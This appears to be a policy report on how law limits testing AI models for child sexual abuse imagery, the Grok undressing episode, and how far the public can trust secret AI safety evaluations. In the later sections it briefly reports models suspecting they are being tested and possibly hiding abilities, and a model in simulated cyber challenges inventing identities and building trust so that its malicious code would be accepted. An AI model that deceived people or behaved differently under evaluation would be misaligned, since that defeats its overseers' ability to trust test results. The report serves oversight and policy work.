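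Hotlines can also give organisations that build detection tools limited, secure access to CSAM. Thorn works this way, and its engineers have to wait for a partner to tell them how a new version performed. Rust-Smith said this slows the work. An ordinary AI engineer might change a classifier and retest it several times in an afternoon, but Thorn's engineers may learn only that something went wrong and have to guess why. This arrangement tests only the detector, because the hotline isn't allowed to generate CSAM with the developer's model.

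### Did legal risk cause the Grok failure?

On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and videos. *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), in The New York Times, describes how users soon asked Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less, and it often complied. On 28 December, Grok made a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. News reports quoted an "apology" from Grok's account, but Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* notes that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, so it is not evidence of what xAI knew or intended. xAI answered Reuters' request for comment with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

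Researchers cited by Lawfare estimated that users were making about 6,700 undressing requests an hour at the peak. AI Forensics, a French nonprofit, estimated that 53% of the images Grok generated showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. On 8 January 2026, xAI began limiting some image requests to paying subscribers but left the feature otherwise unchanged, according to an extract from Pfefferkorn's article published by Stanford CIS, a research centre. By 12 January, regulators in several countries were investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. X's safety team also announced a technical fix, in a statement read out by a presenter in PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream*.

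Pfefferkorn used the episode to argue that the law deters companies from running the tests that would prevent such failures. She also said xAI could and should do more, and she told PBS in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that the solution wasn't as easy as her headline suggested. Her general argument about the law is sound, but Grok is a poor example of it.

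Most of what went wrong would have shown up in a lawful test. xAI could have given Grok photographs of ten consenting adults in ordinary clothes and asked it to put them in bikinis. If Grok complied with even half of such requests, it had about a one in a thousand chance of refusing all ten (0.5¹⁰). xAI could also have decided without testing that Grok shouldn't undress anyone in photographs, which would have removed the need to judge whether someone was 17 or 19.

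xAI's conduct after the launch is harder still to blame on the law. Once the images were public, the company no longer needed a test to discover the problem, and it could have switched the feature off. It had intervened quickly the previous summer when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The Nation (2026), in a hostile opinion piece, pointed out that Musk had promoted a "Spicy" mode for sexual content and that xAI had recently lost several of its trust and safety staff. The technology blog Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agreed with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubted that xAI wanted a much safer model. These are opinions about the company's motives, and none of the reports establishes what xAI tested before launch.

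The episode fits an objection Kale and colleagues consider, that child safety mostly needs companies to apply existing methods properly. They reply that the legal limits on CSAM create extra problems that existing methods can't solve. The objection can be true of some companies and the reply true of others. Legal risk does little to explain why Grok undressed adults, or why the feature stayed available for weeks. It could explain why a more careful company that has blocked the obvious requests still doesn't know how often a disguised request would produce an illegal image of a child. That company would benefit from the British testing defence or the safe harbours proposed in the United States.

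## How can the law permit testing for illegal images?

Britain has passed a law that could let a developer generate CSAM to test whether its model will produce it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they approve. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

### The British testing defence

Section 111 of the Act lets a Secretary of State (a senior minister) make regulations that give approved testers a defence, and section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover. The Act puts no limit on whom ministers can approve. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers could also approve officials in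 their own departments. They will probably approve few testers, since AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* refers to "a small number of organisations".

The purpose of testing can be either to investigate whether somebody has built or adapted technology to make illegal images, or to find out whether an ordinary product could be used that way. The first purpose would let a charity study the modified models that offenders trade. Possessing one of these models is an offence under the same Act, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the UK Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that ministers could let organisations hold them for testing.

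The definition also includes work done "in connection with" a test, which probably covers storing an image long enough to grade it. It is less clear whether a developer could keep the images to train a classifier, because a classifier detects illegal images and can't create them. An earlier version of the clause mentioned keeping information, but applied only to tools for making sexual images of children. The final version covers many more offences but doesn't mention keeping anything, so the regulations will have to settle the question.

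The table shows the main offences in England and Wales. The Act has similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Material | Conduct the defence can cover | Related conduct missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making, possessing or sharing them; possessing a model built to make them | Possessing pornography in which someone pretends to be under 16 |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it; possessing or publishing images of strangulation | Possessing pornography about sex between relatives |
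| Intimate images of adults without consent | Creating a fake one, asking for one or sharing one | Making or supplying a tool that creates them |

The omissions in the first two rows have mattered more since 6 November, when new pornography offences took effect, according to *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm PCB Byrne. The offences apply to AI-generated images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. They also apply to images that someone already had, so a developer that kept such images from an old test may need to delete them.

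Having a "legitimate reason" for possessing one of these images is a defence, and testing a safeguard might well be such a reason. But the tester would have to prove it in court after being charged. Ministers can avoid this by adding the missing offences to the list, which doesn't require a new Act.

### Can anyone use the defence yet?

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence. Ministers don't appear to have laid regulations before Parliament or approved any testers yet. Until they do both, a developer that deliberately generates CSAM in Britain has no more protection than before the Act.

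In the memorandum, the Home Office argued for leaving the details to regulations because AI changes quickly, and the list of organisations that need to test it may change quickly too. The conditions are also likely to be technical, and the offences are serious enough that the conditions need careful drafting. If every new tester needed an Act of Parliament, there could be long periods when nobody was able to examine a new kind of model.

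Those are good reasons for flexibility, but they require trusting the government to impose adequate safeguards. Introducing the defence in November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. The Act allows the regulations to attach conditions to an approval but does not require them to. The regulations may also let ministers suspend or withdraw approval, charge fees to cover their costs, and create offences for breaking the conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty.

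Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations, but they won't vote on whether a particular company can test. The UK government describes that decision as essentially contractual or regulatory. The Act doesn't require ministers to publish the names of approved testers. A company may have good reason to hide where it keeps illegal images, but there seems to be less reason to hide that it has permission to make them.

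The regulations also need to make clear what happens to a tester who breaks a condition. The tester might only have to pay a fine, or might lose the defence and face prosecution for making CSAM. If a late report were enough to lose the defence, employees would be almost as nervous as they are now, but if no breach were enough, a large company could treat the fines as a cost of doing business. It would make sense for testers to keep the defence after a minor breach but lose it if they took images away or made them for some other purpose.

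UK AISI will help the Home Office consult on the conditions with industry, child-safety groups, the police and academics. The government has also promised a group of experts to work on preventing leaks and protecting the researchers' wellbeing. UK AISI and Thorn have published a protocol on what developers and model-hosting sites should do about the risks. Developers can use it without waiting for the regulations, but it gives them no legal protection.

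### Should testing be compulsory?

The defence would let companies test their models but wouldn't require them to. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, tried to change this in March 2026. Her amendment would have made providers assess whether people could use their services to create CSAM, tell the communications regulator Ofcom about any risk within 48 hours, and reduce it within 14 days. The National Crime Agency would have held companies outside the Online Safety Act to the same standard. She told the Lords that "Permission is not enough", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to the voting record in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

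Hanson argued that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act, create legal uncertainty and take police time away from catching offenders. The government preferred to bring more chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Kidron replied that officials had told her this would cover only chatbots, not other generative models. If she was right, the duplication argument is weak, because the amendment would not duplicate any existing duty for image generators outside the Act. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, also reported that Ofcom had admitted it lacked the power to deal with Grok's sexualised images.

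Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservative opposition, asked what standard a company's assessment would have to meet and what would happen if it was superficial, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). A company could try ten obvious requests, see its model refuse them all and report that it had found no risk. Kidron answered that Parliament usually creates a duty first and lets the regulator write the guidance. That is true, but this guidance would be unusually hard to write because nobody yet knows how well lawful proxies predict whether a model will produce CSAM.

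Another peer pointed out that a legal duty would help parents who sue a company over images of their children. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the testing defence but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

Supporters of the amendment stressed how fast the problem was growing. The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 a year earlier. Each report was about a web page, which could contain many images. The total number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. These figures are good evidence of serious abuse, but they don't show which models offenders used or how many mainstream models would fail a test.

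Kidron's amendment required an assessment but didn't say that companies had to generate illegal images, so they could have used lawful proxies straight away. A duty to test directly whether a model can generate such images would have to wait for the regulations. If ministers approve only a few organisations to run that test, most developers would also have to send their models to one of them.

Even a compulsory test before release would leave a large gap in protection. AISI warns that checking a base model can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models. An approved tester could retrain such a model, as an offender might, and measure how quickly it starts to produce CSAM. The developer could use the result to decide whether to release the weights, which it couldn't take back afterwards.

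### A separate reason to test

British law also gives developers a reason to test for fake intimate images of adults. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating them. The offence covers online services as well as software, applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad, and carries a maximum sentence of three years.

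A tool counts if a reasonable person would think its maker or supplier meant it for that use. An app advertised as able to undress women clearly counts. A general image model that does so because its filter is poor is a harder case, and a court might look at how the company marketed the model and responded to complaints.

A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. A company that never tested its model would struggle to prove this, because testing with adult volunteers is lawful and fairly cheap. For a company that did test, records of the tests, the problems found and the resulting changes would be some of the best evidence.

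Section 99 creates different incentives from German law, which may make an executive easier to prosecute once he has read a bad test report. In Britain, ignorance doesn't help the company, because the company has to prove what it did. A director, however, is personally liable only if he consented to the offence or connived in it, so he may still be safer if he hasn't seen the results. The company's lawyers should therefore want the test more than some of its managers do. Once a director has seen a bad result, the safest course is to fix the model before releasing it.

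The testing defence can't yet cover this offence, as the last row of the table shows. A red team that retrains a general model to see how easily someone could turn it into an undressing app might itself be adapting a tool for that purpose. The team could argue that it took all reasonable steps by keeping the model on a locked machine, and anyone helping Ofcom with its online-safety work has a separate defence. Even so, a red team testing for sexual images of children could have clearer protection than one testing for images of adults, which Parliament probably didn't want.

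### What the United States offers

Arkansas's exemption for adversarial testing covers only state charges, because a state can't excuse anyone from obeying federal law. The larger legal risk therefore remains, since the five-year minimum sentence is federal. Prosecutors in another state might also have a case if the company has servers or staff there.

Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that test in good faith. To work well, it would have to cover the two main criminal statutes and the reporting law. If it left out the reporting law, a company that lawfully generated 300 images would still have to report and preserve them all, and NCMEC's staff would spend time on reports with no offender to catch.

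A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to look for known CSAM in their training data, not to test the finished model.

The Justice Department could act faster than Congress, and it has done something similar for computer security. In May 2022, it told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law. To qualify, researchers must be trying to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make people safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a company doesn't qualify.

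Researchers don't have to apply for this protection, so it helps a student as much as a large company. But the policy doesn't change the law. The department can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A similar promise would be even less secure for CSAM. The federal government can prosecute most child-exploitation felonies no matter how long ago they were committed, so an engineer who relied on one administration's policy could be charged under a later one.

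Hacking is also a poor comparison because the owner of a computer can give a researcher permission to attack it, and many companies pay people to do so, but nobody can give permission to make CSAM. A prosecutor can often judge a security researcher's motives by what he did with the flaw, such as whether he reported it or sold it. But an offender may want only to have the images, so his conduct could look much the same as a tester's until someone searched his home.

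For these reasons, deliberate generation of CSAM needs approval in advance, as in the British scheme. A policy like the one from 2022 would suit the more common case in which a company's model unexpectedly produces an illegal image during a lawful test. The existing American defence for fewer than three images may not help if a program has generated 50 overnight. Without waiting for Congress, the department could promise in writing not to prosecute a company that stops, reports the images and follows instructions for handling them. This would remove much of the risk from lawful testing.

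### How to keep an exemption from being abused

A short list of approved testers makes it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher. It also favours large companies, because a university group or small developer may be unable to afford the fees, secure room and specialist staff. A charity or public laboratory could test models for everyone else, but the engineers building those models would then have to wait for results, as Thorn's engineers already do. Large developers that often release image models probably need their own approval, and the others could share a laboratory.

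Individual testers should also need approval, since a respectable company can employ an offender. The regulations could require background checks and two people in the room during every test. They could also ban testers from using real children's names or photographs, to prevent tests from creating new victims.

Testers can limit how many illegal images they make by stopping a test early. A tester who makes 3,000 attempts without getting an illegal image can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the model fails much more often than that, the tester does not need to finish. At a failure rate of 10%, the full test would create about 300 illegal images, but a tester who stopped after the tenth would need only about 100 attempts to learn that the model needed fixing.

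Deleting the images quickly reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because many image models will produce the same picture again from the same prompt, settings and random seed (the number that starts the process). A log of all three is therefore almost as sensitive as the pictures. But a tester who also deletes the log can't reproduce the failure, which makes it harder for the developer to fix and for an inspector to check. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the images after grading them and lock the full log away until the developer has fixed the problem and an inspector has checked it. The tester could also give hotlines the hashes of the images, so that if any leaked, the police wouldn't waste time looking for a child who doesn't exist.

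An inspector needs the legal right to see the material and some independence from the tester. The Home Office may find it difficult to be independent if it approves its own officials as testers. The Internet Watch Foundation has the right experience, but it can't credibly inspect its own tests. The police or Ofcom could inspect tests by either body. The inspector should be able to arrive without warning and compare the number of images generated with the number graded and deleted, because a missing image is the clearest sign that something has gone wrong.

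British approval would not protect anyone from American law. A California company could test its model in London, but its engineers in California couldn't safely open the images or receive copies. The London team would have to send them written descriptions and failure rates, and perhaps the prompts, and the engineers would have to try to fix the model using only those.

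## Can outsiders trust a result when the evidence is secret?

Engineers who can't see a test's illegal images would at least get failure rates. The public usually gets less, perhaps a statement that government experts tested a model and found no serious concern. How reassuring that is depends mainly on how often the test would have caught a dangerous model, which the statement leaves out.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, 20 are dangerous, and the test used to find them never flags a safe one. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, 90 models pass and 10 of those are dangerous, so a model that passes has about an 11% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before the test. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, 82 models pass and 2 of those are dangerous, so the chance falls to about 2.4%. The experts could truthfully publish the same statement in both cases.

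The 20% is invented, and people will disagree about the real figure. They can still agree on how much a clean result should lower the odds of danger, because it multiplies those odds by the share of dangerous models that the test misses.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
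| 75% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 1% |

False alarms matter much less here. If the test that catches half also flagged one safe model in ten, the 11% would rise only to 12%.

Who decides which results to publish matters more than whether the evidence is secret. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and its developer commissions two independent tests that each catch half of dangerous models and never flag safe ones. The developer then publishes only a clean result. A dangerous model has a 75% chance of passing at least one test, so a reader who knew how the result was chosen should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 16%. If the developer had to publish both results and both were clean, that chance would be about 6%.

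A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic said this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model can suspect a test without hiding an ability, but if one dangerous model in five did hide one, a test that would otherwise catch 90% of dangerous models would catch only 72%. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous would then be 6.5% instead of 2.4%.

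### What system cards reveal about outside tests

Most of what the public learns about outside tests comes from the developers' own system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this reporting as inconsistent, even between documents from the same company, and short on detail about methods. Three cards from 2026 show how much the reporting varies.

All three of that year's flagship models had named testers. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on biological red-teaming with CAISI. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

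A tester's name can mislead readers about what the test covered. Two of the Astra sections on UK AISI's work concern alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (whether people can follow its reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour). Neither section shows whether Astra could help someone make a weapon, but a reader who saw only that UK AISI had tested the model might well assume that this work covered weapons.

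The amount of space a card gives to an outside test is a crude but useful measure of disclosure. The CAISI section in the Opus 4.6 card takes up less than a page. The officials may have worked for weeks, but a section that short has little room to explain what access they had, how long they spent, what they tried and what they found. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 gives about a page to UK AISI's alignment tests and about eleven pages to OpenAI's own biological and chemical assessment.

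Readers learn more about access and time from the tests of Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of the card, the blogger Mowshowitz reports that METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That is reassuring, since a test of a weaker version could have missed something. The card also describes a biology exercise that gave 16 participants 16 hours to complete a task about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they couldn't have done it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could publish all this without giving an attacker anything useful.

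The Astra card includes unflattering results from UK AISI, which Notebookcheck quotes. During simulated cyber challenges, the model invented identities to deceive software developers. It also made honest contributions to a simulated project to build trust, so that people would accept its malicious code. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results. It also described steps it took to reduce harmful cyber actions by Astra, including stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did. Readers can see what the company changed, but not how much the changes reduced the behaviour UK AISI had seen.

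A comparison can be informative without revealing any methods. UK AISI judged Claude Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 at cyber tasks but modestly worse, Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 5*. Anyone who already has evidence about Mythos 5's cyber abilities can use this comparison to estimate those of Claude Opus 5.

Published numbers also give outsiders a basis for disputing the developer's conclusions. Shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic couldn't confidently say that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's threshold for accelerating research. He may be wrong, because METR's estimate was for a different internal model. On biology, he agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, the company's threshold for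 help with new weapons, but complained that he couldn't tell what result would have changed the company's mind.

If a card mentions no outside test, a reader can't tell whether the testers found nothing worth reporting, found something secret or never got the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that UK AISI wouldn't get access to either company's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. UK AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so the refusals weren't permanent. A card could make this clear in one sentence by naming the institutes that asked for the model and didn't receive it.

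### The problem with the biology results

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), published by Epoch AI in June 2025, is the best-known criticism of developers' biological tests. It covers eight developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions leaves out most of what makes a weapon hard to build. By then, leading models were scoring near the top of most of the public question sets. Most of the tests that outsiders could check therefore no longer revealed much, and outsiders had to take the results of the private tests on trust.

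Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It would have considered the extra risk significant if people with the model scored five times as high as people with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, so the threshold was apparently 125%. That could make sense if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't said whether it did. It could probably have disclosed the maximum score without helping a terrorist.

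Ho and Berg concluded that fear of spreading dangerous information probably explained only some of the gaps. They pointed out that developers have a reason to test or report too little, since discovering a danger brings restrictions and delay. They had more confidence in outside evaluators, but in two sets of outside tests the evaluators hadn't named the models. Ho and Berg found nothing about biological tests published by four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

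Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Opus 4, because nobody could rule out that it would help an amateur. Weak evidence can justify a precaution, but a company that wants to release a model without one needs a test that would have found the danger if there were one.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticizes the tests themselves more harshly. It urges policymakers to develop more precise threat models and realistic, properly controlled experiments, and not to rely on or require assessments that lack them. More disclosure wouldn't resolve that objection, because a fully described test can still measure the wrong thing.

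### A checklist for test reports

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* came out two months after Epoch's critique. Its creators refined its 28 criteria with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the best performance from the model, the scores, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

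The standard's most useful criterion for someone reading a result that clears a model is that developers state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In the standard's invented example, a model that scores below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, almost certainly lacks an expert's skill at fixing failed experiments. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has that skill, and the developer has to test further. From this, a reader can see that the test is better at ruling out the skill than at confirming it.

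The standard scores only how a test is reported, so even a very poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly. It applies only to question sets, not to expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, though many of its criteria would suit them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it summarised, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report, another 8 were only partly satisfied by any report, and 7 were met by none. No report gave a sample question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

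The individual reports did worse than these totals suggest, because each did well on different criteria. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-described test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19 for any test. All three authors had helped write the standard, so they were marking companies against their own idea of good practice, though they invited the companies to dispute the marks. The three reports came out before the standard existed. They were among the most detailed at the time, so most developers would probably have scored lower.

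One of their examples shows how much an ordinary omission can mislead. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the earlier o1 the same score, 59%, on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio later recommended asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. Scored that way, o1 got 35% and o3 got 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when the easier format may have hidden the improvement. The report mentioned the format, but not how it could affect the scores.

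Reporting doesn't seem to have improved steadily since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that, by some analyses, its quality has declined. Mowshowitz complained that the developer of Mythos 5.2 hadn't said what would change its conclusion, and Reed and colleagues had made the same complaint about all three reports a year earlier. More encouragingly, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to judge High biological capability from those for Critical, and puts other tests under "additional informational assessments". Readers can at least see which results affected the verdict.

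### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

Some secrecy is necessary because a test's answer key can help attackers and its questions can reveal classified intelligence. Even a list of the stages of making a weapon where the model helped most would be useful to an attacker.

Published questions can also end up in later models' training data. In a capability evaluation, this usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because it has memorised some of the answers. In a safeguard test, it makes a model look safer than it is. If a developer trains its model to refuse 500 published prompts, the model will look very safe on those prompts but may still answer other harmful ones. For someone worried about false reassurance, this risk is therefore a better reason to hide safeguard tests than to hide capability evaluations.

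Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. Suppose officials treat a score of 60% or higher as worrying, and the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions. A model that knows 65% of the answers will probably score about 58.5%, which is low enough to pass. If the test were public, a chemist would eventually notice the mistakes, but only the few people with access can check a secret test, and they may be the people who wrote it.

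Commercial interest makes this worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. People who favour openness chose these cases, and most companies don't commit fraud. But a developer can mislead people about a secret test without lying, by choosing the tester who finds less, allowing too little time, or describing a narrow result in broad language.

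The Volkswagen case also supports some secrecy. The official laboratory procedure was public, and the company's software detected it and turned on the pollution controls. Researchers exposed the deception by driving the cars on ordinary roads, a test the software didn't detect, and then publishing their method. An AI tester could similarly keep the next set of questions secret while being open about the method, the staff and the error rate.

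Developers have a strong case for hiding dangerous questions, answers and intelligence, but it doesn't seem to extend to the number of questions, the hours spent, the pass mark, whether the model's refusals were on, or how often the graders disagreed. When a developer withholds those as well, readers can reasonably ask why. Anthropic, for example, did not report how many harmless prompts it used to test its nuclear classifier.

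### Disclosing the method but not the content

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample question about modifying a dangerous organism, with the organism, the characteristic to change and nearly all of the answer censored. Readers can still see that the question asks for genetic targets, laboratory steps, safety measures and a way to check the result, and that the steps in a good answer run to about 600 words, which is enough to distinguish a demanding test from a quiz. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single question does little to help later models memorise the others.

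The developer could still choose its most impressive question. Under the standard, the developer should say whether the sample is typical, but the sample would be more convincing if someone outside the company picked the question at random and then censored it.

A company can also publish a long report with parts removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to company policy, including changes to the scope of redactions and the review of its reports, and a new threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Disclosing a changed threshold matters when the evidence is secret, because a model that failed under the old threshold can pass under the new one even though nobody has learned anything more about it.

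### Reviewers who can see the evidence

When details are too dangerous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. For classified tests, the reviewers would need security clearances.

Such a statement should describe what the reviewers did. "We reviewed the evaluation and found it appropriate" could mean that they only read a summary. "We regraded 50 randomly chosen answers and disagreed with the original grade on three" is much more informative and reveals no more about the weapon. The review is not independent if the same agency wrote the questions, graded the answers and issued the statement.

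Reviewers also need to be able to publish criticism without the developer's permission. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse among other things, says it pays for its own public assessments and controls their conclusions. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. That doesn't make its results wrong, but it is a connection that readers should know about when they see how Nvidia's models score. (In one of its recent tests, of resistance to hidden instructions, an Nvidia model came last.)

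### Sealed tests and planted weaknesses

A tester can fix the questions and pass mark in advance, keep them secret, and publish a hash of the file, which is a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. A cleared reviewer can later check the file against the hash without making the file public. The check would reveal whether the developer or the agency had replaced hard questions or moved the pass mark because it disliked the result. It wouldn't show whether the test was good in the first place.

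None of these measures shows what share of dangerous models the test catches, which is the figure required in the clean-result example. An independent team could estimate it by preparing 20 copies of a model's safeguards, each with a different hidden fault, and mixing them with sound copies. If the testers find 18 of the 20 faults, they can publish that figure without describing the faults.

With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the chance of danger was 20% before testing, a clean result would lower it to between 0.25% and 7.4%. This range is wide but far more informative than "no serious concern". The estimate also assumes real weaknesses are about as hard to find as the planted ones, and the people planting faults may not think of the strangest ones.

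Planting works less well for capability evaluations, because it would be reckless to teach a model to make a weapon just to check a test. Testers could instead run a shortened test on older models that experts have already examined at length, and check whether the results match the experts' conclusions.

### Borrowing from intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies regularly ask people to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence. American analysts are supposed to distinguish between how likely something is and how confident they are in the evidence for it. AI testers could do the same by writing, for example, "It is unlikely that this model would help a beginner make a known weapon. Our confidence is low, because we had an early version for four days." This would give readers two separate reasons for doubt. Anthropic said of Mythos 5.1 that it held its judgment about new weapons "with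 some uncertainty", which is honest but could refer to either the likelihood or the confidence in the evidence.

Confident language can also make a weak case sound strong. In October 2002, American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They were wrong, and the public couldn't examine the sources until after the invasion.

Readers need some record of how often the people making these statements are right. Predictions about weapons make it hard to build one, because attacks are so rare that a careless agency could go years without an obvious mistake. Testers could also make predictions that the public can check sooner, such as an 80% chance that no outside researcher will report a universal jailbreak within three months of release. If an agency made 20 such predictions at 80% and only 9 came true, readers would know to discount its confidence in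 claims based on evidence they can't see.

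## Who should hold the knowledge and run the tests?

Developers and governments can replace a tester whose predictions keep failing only if someone else has the knowledge and the legal right to take over, and for nuclear weapons and CSAM, hardly anyone does.

A country could arrange the work in four ways. Developers could hire specialists, or get security clearances for their own staff, and test their own models. Government bodies could run the tests. Independent organisations could run them under a government licence. Or the country could divide the work by field, so that weapons laboratories test for nuclear misuse and virologists outside government test for biological misuse. The United States has a mostly voluntary mixture of all of these except licensed independent testing, which Congress is considering.

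### Matching the test to the tester

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a method for choosing who should write a test: a government institute working alone, an institute with hired experts, an outside group with a grant, or an AI company. They focus mainly on writing tests, but acknowledge that writing and running a test can be hard to separate because testers may need to adapt their prompts to each model.

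The first of the method's two steps is to work out who is able to write the test. The table applies the paper's criteria to three tests, but only the biological one closely resembles the paper's own examples. The first four criteria concern the danger and the last four the method.

| Criterion | Can the model correct a nuclear-weapon design? | Does it help beginners make a harmless virus? | Will it generate CSAM? |
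|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Cleared weapon scientists | Virologists and laboratory trainers | Police, hotlines and child-safety groups |
| Sensitivity of the information | Secret by law | Mostly unclassified | Illegal to make or possess |
| Urgency | Lower, since attackers still need nuclear material | High, since models are improving quickly | High, since offenders already make such images |
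| Incentive to prevent the harm | Strongest in government | Stronger in government than in companies | Strongest among police and child-safety groups |
| Access to the model | A copy in a secure system | A version with safeguards reduced | The image generator, and sometimes the weights |
| Cost | High, mainly for security | High for a realistic trial | High for security and staff welfare |
| Skill in testing models | High | Moderate | High |
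| Ease of checking the test | Only cleared people can | Other scientists can repeat it | Only people with legal permission can |

The second step is to choose among the capable candidates. Thurnherr and colleagues ask who would be fastest and who is independent enough. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they also ask whether a public body would notice a bad test.

For the nuclear test, the first step rules out almost everyone except the government, since a retired weapon designer can't lawfully mark the model's answers for a company. For advanced biological weapons, the paper would likewise give public bodies the tests that need classified information and deep access to the model.

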